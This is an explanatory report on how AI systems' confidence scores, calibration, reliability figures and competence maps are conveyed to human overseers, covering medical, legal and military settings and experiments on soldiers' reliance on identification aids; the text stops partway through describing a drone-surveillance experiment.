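# Communicating AI uncertainty and limits of competence to human overseers

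## Confidence scores, reliability indicators and competence maps

Communicating AI uncertainty means telling the people who supervise an AI system how far they can rely on its answers. These *overseers* must accept, check or overrule what the system produces. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans alongside a diagnostic program and a pilot with an automatic warning system. Most current systems are neural networks, which compute an output from an input using millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Usually nobody can say why a given input led to a given output. Counting how often the outputs were right is much easier, and some researchers and rule-makers want overseers to have such counts where explanations are missing.

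*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a doctor whose diagnostic tool sorts patients by breast cancer risk. Suppose the tool puts a patient in the low-risk group and the doctor cannot follow the calculation. She could still learn three things. A *confidence score* is the system's own estimate of the probability that this output is correct, say 90%. A *reliability indicator* is a measure of how often the system has been right, overall or under stated conditions, perhaps for 72% of last year's patients. A *competence map* describes the kinds of case on which the system does well or fails. It might show that the tool is dependable for women over fifty and poor for women under forty.

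Confidence scores have several sources. A network that sorts cases into classes computes a raw number for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to one. Developers read the largest share as the probability that the answer is right. They can also measure agreement, either by asking a language model the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer, or by training several models separately and comparing their outputs. Bhatt and colleagues rate such groups of models, called ensembles, among the best methods available but also among the most computationally demanding, since every model has to be trained and run. Language models can also state their confidence in words, and this report later discusses how well those statements match accuracy.

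A reliability indicator requires results from running the system on cases with known answers. A competence map requires the same results, broken down by type of case. This breakdown can reveal weaknesses that an overall success rate would hide. For example, breast cancer is more common in older women, so the training data may include few young patients and the system may err more often on them. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls each type of case a *regime*, with separate error rates for the person, the system and the two combined. An overseer needs to know the person's error rate too, because a system that does poorly on one type of case may still do better than she does. Developers seldom publish this information. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 17.4% of the model cards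 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and their documentation, had the section on bias, risks and limitations filled in.

Reliability indicators, competence maps and confidence scores all express a success rate over some group of cases, but the group differs. A reliability indicator covers everything in the test record, a competence map covers cases of the same kind, and a well-calibrated confidence score covers all the answers that received the same score. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) observe in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case, not on average. Confidence scores come closest to that because they can vary with every detail of the input. But the system produces these scores itself, so somebody has to check them against results before an overseer can use them.

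### Calibration and discrimination

A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy at every confidence level, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. No single case can show whether a system is calibrated. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that an image classifier mislabelled, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% confidence and the other as a stone wall with 88%. Such errors are consistent with perfect calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated system gets 17% of its answers wrong when its confidence is 83%.

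The usual summary measure is the *expected calibration error*. An evaluator sorts the answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its band's share of the answers. For example, suppose a system gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 80%. It gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 60%. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

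A second system gives the same 100 answers but attaches a confidence of 72% to every one. Since 72 of the 100 are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help an overseer who has time to check only some of the answers decide which ones to check. The scores lack *discrimination*, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Bhatt and colleagues make the same point about a model that always reports the base rate. The problem can also arise in practice when systems are trained to be calibrated. *CALIBER* (2026), which presents a training method for language models' confidence, checks that the scores have not collapsed into an uninformative average.

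A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. The table applies these measures to the same 100 answers, 28 of them wrong, and also shows what an overseer would find by checking the 40 least confident.

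| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Errors found in 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.198 | 16 |
| 72% on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.202 | about 11 (chosen at random) |
| 80% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.192 | 16 |

The system in the second row has a lower calibration error than the one in the first, but the overseer is better off with the first. Reporting 80% instead of 90%, as in the third row, corrects the calibration without changing the discrimination.

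The calibration error depends on how the evaluator draws the bands and is sensitive to small test sets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. In the example, with 60 answers in a band, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about five points, which is half the gap that produced the calibration error of 0.06.

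### Overconfident networks and a cheap repair

Much of the current interest in calibration goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared LeNet, a five-layer network of 1990s design, with ResNet, a 110-layer network, on a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 16.5%. Guo and colleagues attributed the problem to training but did not claim to have proved the cause. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the penalty it minimises by raising the network's confidence in those answers, and the inflated confidence carries over to new cases where it is not justified.

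Their repair, *temperature scaling*, divides the raw class numbers by a single constant T before softmax converts them into shares. A T above 1 pulls the shares closer together. The developer picks the T that best fits a set of cases held back from training. The order of the classes does not change, so the system's answers and accuracy stay the same. On the ResNet, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

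On a yes-or-no question, setting T to 1.6 lowers a confidence of 90% to 80% and a confidence of 60% to 56%. The same setting would reduce the error in the worked example from 0.06 to under 0.02. The error cannot reach zero because a single constant changes every score, including those that were already correct.

It is no longer safe to assume that image classifiers are overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer networks were underconfident on images like those they were trained on. One of them, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older and less accurate design. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's error to 0.016, so the method still works, at least on familiar images. Guo and colleagues had assumed that the training data, the test data and the data used to fit the scaling all came from the same source.

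### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar cases

An overseer cannot tell from a confidence score of 60% alone why a system is uncertain. Researchers distinguish two main kinds of uncertainty: *aleatoric*, which comes from noise in the world, and *epistemic*, which comes from missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a vocabulary question. Studying a fair coin further will not help anyone predict whether it lands heads or tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

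Different sources of uncertainty call for different responses. If the doctor's tool is uncertain because of an unreliable clinical test, she can order a better one. If it is uncertain because it has data on few patients like this one, she should turn to someone who has seen more. The same holds for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions of their own. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) pairs an ambiguous request with asking for clarification, and a gap in factual knowledge with looking the fact up or deferring to someone else.

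Ordinary confidence scores are a poor measure of a model's ignorance. Softmax divides 100% among the available classes, whatever the input. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will divide 100% between cat and dog when shown a picture of a bicycle, and nothing in the calculation measures how far the bicycle is from the training data. Calibration doesn't solve this, because it is measured on a particular set of cases and may not hold for others. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a result from Ovadia and colleagues, who showed that calibration gets worse when the data shift, even where accuracy partly holds up.

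Temperature scaling can worsen calibration when the data change. Hekler and colleagues corrupted images with noise, blur and similar damage at five levels of severity. At the worst level, EVA, one of the newer networks, had a calibration error 0.034 higher with scaling than without it. Scaling had probably raised the underconfident network's confidence to match its accuracy on clean images, and its accuracy then fell on the corrupted ones. Changes in data are routine in practice. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them after changes of scanner, patient population, laboratory procedure or location. Some methods improved calibration on the changed data, but often made it worse on the kind of data the models were trained on.

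More training data may not help either if the data come from the wrong source. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small construction that can be illustrated with two hospitals. All the training records come from hospital A, where each outcome is a coin toss. At hospital B, one unknown fact determines every outcome. A million more records from A would leave a prediction about B at fifty-fifty, but a single record from B would reveal that fact and make the prediction certain.

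Young also proves that, under some conditions, separately trained models come to agree completely even though the uncertainty remains, so agreement is not proof of knowledge. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles were among the most effective ways to maintain calibration through a shift. Both findings can hold, because a method can help on average across eight tasks and still give no warning on the kind of case missing from its training data. A competence map has an advantage in such cases if its makers marked the untested regions as untested.

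### From trust to reliance

Whether this information is accurate is a separate question from whether it changes what the overseer does. Much of the vocabulary for the second question comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to the consequences. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. *Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust can be too high, as with the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. It can also be too low, as with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

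Overseers need more than an average level of trust that matches average performance, for the same reason that they need more than a constant 72%. Lee and See therefore add *resolution*, which is how finely trust varies with capability, and *specificity*, which is whether trust is tied to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A competence map should help overseers decide which functions to trust, and a confidence score should help them decide whether to trust the system at a particular moment.

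*Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten counted every correct final decision made with right advice as appropriate reliance, even if the person had reached the same answer unaided. Another ten used a stricter measure: when the person and the system disagreed at first, they measured whether the person then switched to right advice and rejected wrong advice. The stricter measure is more informative because initial agreement doesn't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

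Many studies report ratings of trust instead, and a change in those ratings does not show that decisions improved. If the 100 answers in the earlier example are all to yes-or-no questions, an overseer who accepts everything follows 28 wrong answers and is right 72 times. Suppose a warning then lowers her trust, and she rejects half the answers at random. She now follows only 14 wrong answers, so over-reliance has halved, but she also rejects 36 right ones, and her accuracy drops to 50%.

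Zhou and colleagues observed a similar gap among 500 people considering language models as a source of health information. Some saw only a generic disclaimer, while others read cards that described specific risks. The cards lowered reported trust moderately (by 0.45 standard deviations) and did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, the participants who understood language models least were the most confident about when to rely on one. Nobody in the experiment had to accept or reject an answer of known correctness, so even the confidence ratings are only indirect evidence of how people would decide.

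A more demanding standard is *complementarity*, in which the person and the system together do better than either alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) formalises this as the team's loss being lower than either party's alone. The standard is relative, so a team that errs on 39% of cases meets it if each party alone errs on 40%. It can be measured only once the right answers are known, so it cannot guide the overseer through the case in front of her. Teams sometimes meet it. In an inventory-management experiment, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an average score of 0.534 for people working with a language model, against 0.484 for the better of the two alone.

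*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) emphasises that whether a team can reach it depends partly on where the errors fall. Suppose a doctor working alone would err on 20 of the 100 cases, and all 20 are among the 28 that the system gets wrong. If the final decision has to be either her answer or the system's, she would still make 20 errors even if she knew exactly when to accept the system's answer.

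## Proposals and rules that ask for reliability information instead of explanations

Most research on making AI systems transparent has tried to explain their outputs, for example by showing which parts of a scan led to a diagnosis. Bhatt and colleagues want developers to report the system's uncertainty too. They call uncertainty a "complementary" form of transparency in their abstract and an "alternative" one in their introduction, but their argument supports only the first description. A doctor may not be able to tell from an explanation alone whether a diagnosis is wrong, or whether the system had too little information to make one. The two kinds of information can also be combined, as in CLUE, a method that identifies which features of an input make a model uncertain.

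A doctor can use a probability to weigh one mistake against another. In Bhatt and colleagues' breast cancer example, telling a patient with cancer that she is healthy is 100 times as bad as telling a healthy patient that she has cancer. If the probability of cancer is p, the expected loss is 100p for reporting "healthy" and 1 − p for reporting "cancer". Reporting "cancer" has the lower expected loss whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. A patient with a 3% risk therefore belongs in the high-risk group, even though she is probably healthy. A list of the features behind the prediction would not show the doctor where to set that threshold.

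This only works if the probabilities are right. If 3% of the patients with a stated risk of 0.5% turn out to have cancer, the doctor will send the wrong people home. A low expected calibration error does not rule this out, because it is an average. Bhatt and colleagues therefore treat calibration as a precondition for transparency. They also warn that people may not understand accurate numbers. In a 2010 survey they cite, 20% of German and American participants could not pick out the largest disease risk from 1%, 5% and 10%.

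### Justified belief without an explanation

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) argues that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time. The person does not have to know how the system computed the output. Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls this view *computational reliabilism*. It adapts a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

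Durán's earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, defined reliability by frequency. In the 2026 chapter, Durán prefers propensity, meaning what the system would tend to do across an appropriate range of cases, including cases it has not yet met. Overseers also care about propensity, because each case they face is new, but they can't read it directly from a good track record.

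Durán infers reliability from what he calls reliability indicators, which include much more than measured success rates. Some concern technical performance, such as accuracy on test cases, the handling of data, and whether similar methods have worked before. Others concern the system's scientific basis, such as whether its developers drew on relevant experts and built accepted concepts and theories into it. A third group is social and includes attempts to replicate the results and debate among specialists over whether to accept them. Durán compares this to how people come to trust a microscope, based on the optics behind its design, the skill of its user, and a scientific community able to judge what the user reports seeing.

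Durán includes so much because he thinks even a high success rate can justify nothing. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had criminal convictions or were wanted by the police from people without convictions. The network reached an AUROC of 0.954. Durán treats this as 95% accuracy, which is a different measure, but his objection would apply to either. Nothing in criminology supports inferring criminality from a face, and who counts as a criminal depends on laws that vary between places and change over time. The test showed only that the network could reproduce the labels in one collection of photographs.

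Ordinary medical software can have the same problem. Bhatt and colleagues describe an algorithm that used medical spending as a stand-in for illness and severely underestimated how common illness was among Black patients. A system like that could have an excellent record at predicting spending, so an overseer who receives a success rate needs to know what the testers counted as success.

Durán also accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgment of local clinicians. (A mismatch does not prove that the program was wrong, only that the American results did not settle how it would fit practice elsewhere.)

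Computational reliabilism is hard to turn into instructions for an overseer. Durán leaves open how much weight each indicator should get and what to do when they conflict. For example, a radiologist gets no rule for judging a tool that has good test scores but a weak scientific basis, and that experts disagree about. Durán's account is more useful to the researchers and regulators who decide whether to adopt a system than to the person who has to accept or reject its next answer.

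### Drugs, dogs and weapons

Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that careful testing is a better guide in medicine than a plausible account of why something should work, because medical theories are often incomplete or mistaken. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. London wanted regulators to restrict each AI system to the specific tasks on which tests had confirmed its accuracy, which would in effect make a map of the system's competence legally binding.

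Wood (2024) makes a similar argument about weapons in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. He agrees that explanations help the engineers who design and repair a system, but he expects them to be much less useful during an operation. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read them. If a soldier supervises it, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read. The soldier mainly needs to know when the system will work and when it won't.

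Wood thinks soldiers should acquire this knowledge as dog handlers do, by training with the particular system they will use. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, including sniffing for food that might be there and sniffing for food it knows is there. He doubts a stranger could learn to do the same from a written description. He also worries that explanations would lead commanders to think anyone with general training could operate any system.

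Wood's handler has something like a competence map but learned it from experience, so Wood is not asking for a printed success rate either. Such learning depends on feedback. A dog owner soon finds out whether there was food, but the operator of a targeting system may never find out whether the system identified the target correctly, and a software update can change the system's behaviour overnight. Wood supports his view with analogies and past accidents rather than experiments like those on soldiers using combat identification aids.

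### What the law requires people to be told

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires information about both accuracy and explanations for systems it classes as high-risk, but the accuracy requirement is firmer. Article 15 requires providers (the companies that develop the systems) to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires them to also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups of people. Providers must also describe the system's ability to supply information that explains its output, but only "where applicable".

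Article 14 requires the system to be provided to overseers in a form that enables them to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically.

None of the three articles expressly requires a confidence score for each output. The maker of the earlier cancer tool could state in the instructions that it is right for 72% of patients and does poorly for women under forty, but show the doctor only "low risk". It is unclear whether that would satisfy the duty to let her interpret the output correctly. The articles set no minimum accuracy and do not mention calibration. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so the doctor may depend on her hospital to pass the information on. Data Protection Report's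 *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a separate duty, which already applies, requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

Technical standards may answer some of these questions, but the EU's standardisation committee has not yet published them. The EU has postponed the high-risk obligations partly to give the committee time. According to National Law Review, an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems embedded in regulated products, including medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Articles 13 to 15.

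Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them. For example, a rejected loan applicant can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The loan officer who oversees the system gets an accuracy figure, but gets reasons for its output only if the system can produce them.

### What weapon operators need to know

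The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The 2023 version of the U.S. Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training must teach operators and commanders what the system's autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes. Wood notes that the department also lists explainability as a relevant factor.

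The directive does not specify how operators should learn the system's limits, and it does not require a success rate or confidence score. Feedback on status could mean a light showing that the sensors are working, and the operator would still not know how likely it is that the vehicle on the screen is a tank.

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), set a more demanding standard. UNIDIR (2021) summarises the widely held view behind it, that military AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. The 2020 report distinguishes a system's technical predictability from its predictability in operation. Wood quotes Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may work exactly as designed, but nobody can foresee all its movements without knowing what is in the tunnels.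 Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and that what matters is whether people can predict how the drone will respond to each thing it might find. That would require a competence map covering obstacles that the testers may not have thought of.

Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, summarise the institute's finding that predictability and understandability are not fixed and cannot be measured universally. Both depend partly on the operator and the surroundings, so a figure from the test range may not hold for another unit in another place. They add that testing may not cover every problem a complex system might encounter in a complex environment.

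Later commentary has not settled how much operators must understand. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, observes that armed forces are more willing to give their own operators a general understanding of a system than to let outsiders evaluate it. She asks whether a commander needs to know how each part of a system connects to the others, but gives no general answer. Secrecy makes the case for success rates weaker for military systems than for medicine, because outsiders can examine a published drug trial but may be unable to check a military's claim that its system is right 95% of the time.

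In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, expects states to use test results to judge trustworthiness as a matter of degree. He suggests that they set different thresholds for different uses. A decision to use nuclear weapons might require a score of ten out of ten. Lawyers would apply the thresholds when reviewing a weapon before a state acquires it, and commanders could then assume that the weapon was lawful within its documented limits. Under this scheme, most of the reliability information goes to the reviewer, and the operator gets a list of permitted uses.

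Only one of Boothby's requests would give the operator information during use. Boothby wants testers to establish whether the system reliably warns when it is not working as designed, whether because of hacking, corrupted software or some other cause. Testers would need a complete list of possible causes, which is hard to reconcile with the UNIDIR finding that tests cannot cover everything. Such a warning would also miss errors that a system makes while working as designed, which Boothby recognises do occur.

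### Exceptions to a good record

Even an accurate success rate for similar cases can mislead an overseer who has to decide about a single case. Durán discusses a network, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk to patients with pneumonia. It rated patients who also had asthma as low-risk, which was accurate for past patients because hospitals had treated those with asthma more intensively. A hospital that used the score to send such patients home would have withdrawn the care that kept their risk low.

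No success rate would have revealed the danger, even one broken down by type of patient, because the predictions were correct for asthma patients too. Caruana and colleagues knew about the problem because a simpler model, trained on the same data, had produced a readable rule that asthma lowers risk. Any doctor could see that this was not a reason to withhold care. This seems to me the best single case for explanations, but it supports giving them to developers and medical reviewers before a system goes into use, which Wood also favours. It does not show that a doctor with a few minutes per patient would have spotted the flaw.

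Tests are also poor at detecting rare errors. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a mistake. The philosopher Paul Humphreys uses the phrase "statistically insignificant but serious errors" for failures that barely affect the average but do great harm. For a decision like the one in Boothby's nuclear example, no feasible number of tests could justify a score of ten out of ten.

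### Reasons for commanders and courts

The law of war prohibits attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. According to the Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox*, commanders cannot exercise the judgment the law requires if nobody can reconstruct why a system selected a target. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the campaign group Article 36, likewise treats opacity as an obstacle to holding people accountable for what a weapon does.

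The objection is stronger for some systems than for others. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish programs that process intelligence, for instance by detecting vehicles in images, from programs that recommend targets, and they argue that criticisms of one type do not always apply to another. Testers can check whether a vehicle was a tank, so a success rate for detection has a clear meaning, but they have no comparable way to check whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. A commander can reasonably use a measured error rate as one input to that judgment, but a claimed 95% success rate at judging proportionality would only measure how often the program agreed with whoever labelled the test cases.

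Spazian and colleagues hold that courts and investigators examining an attack need to understand why the system behaved as it did. Boothby accepts that human decision-makers err too, but thinks people can identify and learn from human mistakes in a way that may not be possible with AI. Even without that explanation, reliability information can help a court judge the earlier decision to use the system. The court can ask whether the commander knew the error rate and used the system only in the conditions where testers had measured it. Responsibility could still be hard to assign. Spazian and colleagues point out that everyone knows autonomous systems sometimes fail, which may be grounds for anticipating harm, but that nobody may have been able to anticipate the particular failure.

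### Opponents who choose the cases

A measured success rate applies to new cases only if they resemble the test cases, and an enemy has a strong reason to make them different. Suppose a system identifies 98% of vehicles correctly in tests, and the 2% it gets wrong are the vehicles under one type of netting. An enemy who learns this could put the netting on every vehicle. The success rate would then drop to zero even though the software has not changed, and the system's confidence scores may stay high.

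Directive 3000.09 includes adversary action in what operators must learn about, and Article 15 of the AI Act requires resilience against attempts to manipulate a system, but neither can guarantee that a system will withstand a trick its testers did not try. An explanation might help if it showed that the system was responding to the netting rather than the vehicle. Operators can also use ordinary intelligence, such as reports that the enemy has bought a great deal of netting, to decide that the old success rate no longer applies.

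The comparison with drugs is weakest here, because a pill does not change after its trial and diseases do not usually adapt to defeat it, though bacteria do evolve resistance. Knowledge of mechanisms also matters more in medicine than the aspirin example suggests. Durán describes how a drug-discovery program, BenevolentAI, led researchers to propose baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for COVID-19. Other scientists knew which signals in the body the drug blocks, so they could warn that it could weaken some patients' defences against viruses without waiting for a count of harmed patients. They relied on their understanding of the drug rather than of the program's calculations, which fits Durán's view that the knowledge needed to judge an output can come from outside the system.

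### Explanations that mislead

Explanations can also mislead overseers. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a program marks the parts of a dog photograph that support a given label. The marks for "Siberian husky" look almost the same as those for "transverse flute". An overseer who saw only the marks for "Siberian husky" might conclude that the program had recognised the dog for good reasons. Marijan describes a related weakness in *surrogate models*, which are simple models that imitate a complex one in a form people can read. They only approximate the original, and some scholars call the result an "ersatz understanding".

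In 1988, in one of the deadliest errors involving a military computer system, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood attributes this to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and failures of cooperation, and argues that better communication between units could have prevented it. He may be right, but the case doesn't favour success rates over explanations, because a crew already too confident in its equipment could have taken a high success rate as further reassurance.

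Success rates are easier to check than explanations. Anyone with the system's answers and the true outcomes can recount the errors, but it is often unclear how to test whether an explanation describes what a network actually did. Success rates lose this advantage when the outcomes are secret, disputed or never known, as is often the case in war. Checking also shows only whether the information is accurate, so researchers need experiments to establish whether overseers make better decisions with a confidence score than with an explanation.

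## Soldiers and pilots told how reliable their decision aid is

Military and aviation researchers began testing the effects of reliability information well before neural networks became common, because soldiers and pilots already used detectors and alarms that made mistakes. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defence research project, describes one such device, designed to stop infantry soldiers from shooting their own side. An interrogator mounted on the rifle sends out a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply means "friend", but no reply means only "unknown", because the person in the sights could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken.

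Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people decide whether to shoot figures in a simulation, with and without such an aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the experimenters told half the participants how reliable its ambiguous signal was, meaning how often a person who gave no reply was an enemy.

The team measured changes in people's willingness to fire to see how much they relied on the aid. They used signal detection theory, which describes an observer with two numbers. The first, d′, measures how well she tells enemies from friends, and the second, *response bias*, measures how readily she fires when unsure. The team calculated both from the percentages of enemies and friends she shot. Someone who shoots 84% of enemies and 16% of friends has a d′ of 2 and no response bias. Someone who shoots 93% of enemies and 31% of friends has almost the same d′ but is readier to fire.

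The best response bias depends on the odds that the target is an enemy. If 80% of the people who give no reply are enemies, the odds are 4 to 1. A soldier who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad should then fire unless what she sees favours "friend" by more than 4 to 1. If only 60% are enemies, she should hold her fire when what she sees favours "friend" by more than 1.5 to 1. The experimenters could calculate the best bias for each condition and compare it with what people did. A bias that shifted too far between conditions indicated over-reliance on the aid, and one that shifted too little indicated under-reliance.

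Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who didn't. Bryant reports that people had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves. He also reports that people who believed the aid was accurate tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief in its accuracy was not closely related to reliance.

Better reliance in this sense can lead to more friendly fire, because a soldier who learns that most silent figures are enemies becomes more willing to shoot all of them, including friends with broken transponders. The experimenters counted this as an improvement because they had decided in advance how serious each mistake was. An army that considered friendly fire much worse than a missed enemy would want a different bias. Another experiment in the Canadian project suggests that expectations can also do harm without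 any benefit. When 28 reservists read that there was a general threat in the area, they reported more enemies. They were not significantly better at recognising the real ones, and they mistook friends and civilians for enemies slightly more often.

How reliability is displayed also matters. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared a pie chart with a mesh that degraded as reliability fell, showing each either within the identification signal or separately. According to Bryant, the mesh helped people tell friends from enemies, and combining the signal with its reliability led to more appropriate reliance. With a separate gauge, a soldier has to look in two places and combine the information herself.

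Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had already studied a similar task in 2002, using 200 slides of military terrain, some of which showed a soldier in camouflage. After the last slide, they told half the participants how many errors their aid had made. Those participants rated the aid more favourably, whether it was a machine or another person. In 2003 the same group found that people who saw an aid make errors came to distrust even a reliable one, unless they knew why it might err. Knowing why led them to rely on the aid more, even when that was unwarranted. A favourable opinion of an aid is therefore weak evidence that someone will use it well.

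### Three ways to state one detector's record

Researchers have disclosed quite different numbers as "reliability". Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, argue that these differences may help explain why only some experiments found a benefit. They sort the numbers into three types.

The *overall success rate* is the share of all cases that the detector gets right. The *predictive value* of an alarm is the share of alarms that are true, and the predictive value of silence is the share of silences in which there is no threat. The *hit rate* is the share of real threats that set off the alarm. It usually comes with a *correct rejection rate*, the share of harmless cases in which the detector stays silent. Doctors call these last two rates sensitivity and specificity.

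Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with an airport scanner. Its hit rate is 95% and its correct rejection rate is also 95%, so it sounds falsely for 5% of harmless bags. Threats make up 1% of cases. Out of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, which is about 16%. The same calculation in probabilities uses Bayes' rule:

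P(threat | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

When the alarm sounds, the officer wants to know whether there is a threat. The predictive value is the probability that there is one. To calculate it from the hit rate, she would need to know how common threats are and apply Bayes' rule, which people find hard. They often ignore the rarity of threats, or mistake the 95% hit rate for the chance that an alarm is true.

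The overall success rate is easier to understand but can leave out important information. This scanner is right for 95% of bags, but a broken scanner that never sounded would be right for 99%. The overall rate also doesn't show that the officer should treat the two signals very differently, since an alarm is right 16% of the time and silence is right 99.95% of the time.

However, the predictive value changes with the base rate, the share of cases that contain a threat, more than the hit rate does. If threats made up 10% of bags instead of 1%, the same scanner's alarms would be right 68% of the time. If they made up 0.1%, the alarms would be right about 2% of the time. A manufacturer can measure a hit rate in a laboratory and print it in the manual, but somebody has to work out the predictive value for the place where the scanner is used. The U.S. directive on autonomous weapons does not specify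 which of these figures operators should learn.

Low predictive values are common because dangerous events are rare and designers are reluctant to miss them. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite air traffic control systems in which well over half of collision warnings may be false. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, report that people tend to respond slowly or stop responding when most alarms are false, an effect researchers call "cry wolf".

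### The drone surveillance experiment

Du and colleagues tested all three types of number in one experiment. Sixty students each did two jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, which stood for controlling a group of drones, and they watched for a person in four photographs from the drones. An automated detector called out "Danger" when it registered a threat. The students could see only one display at a time, and each switch took half a second, so checking the photographs took time away from the joystick task.

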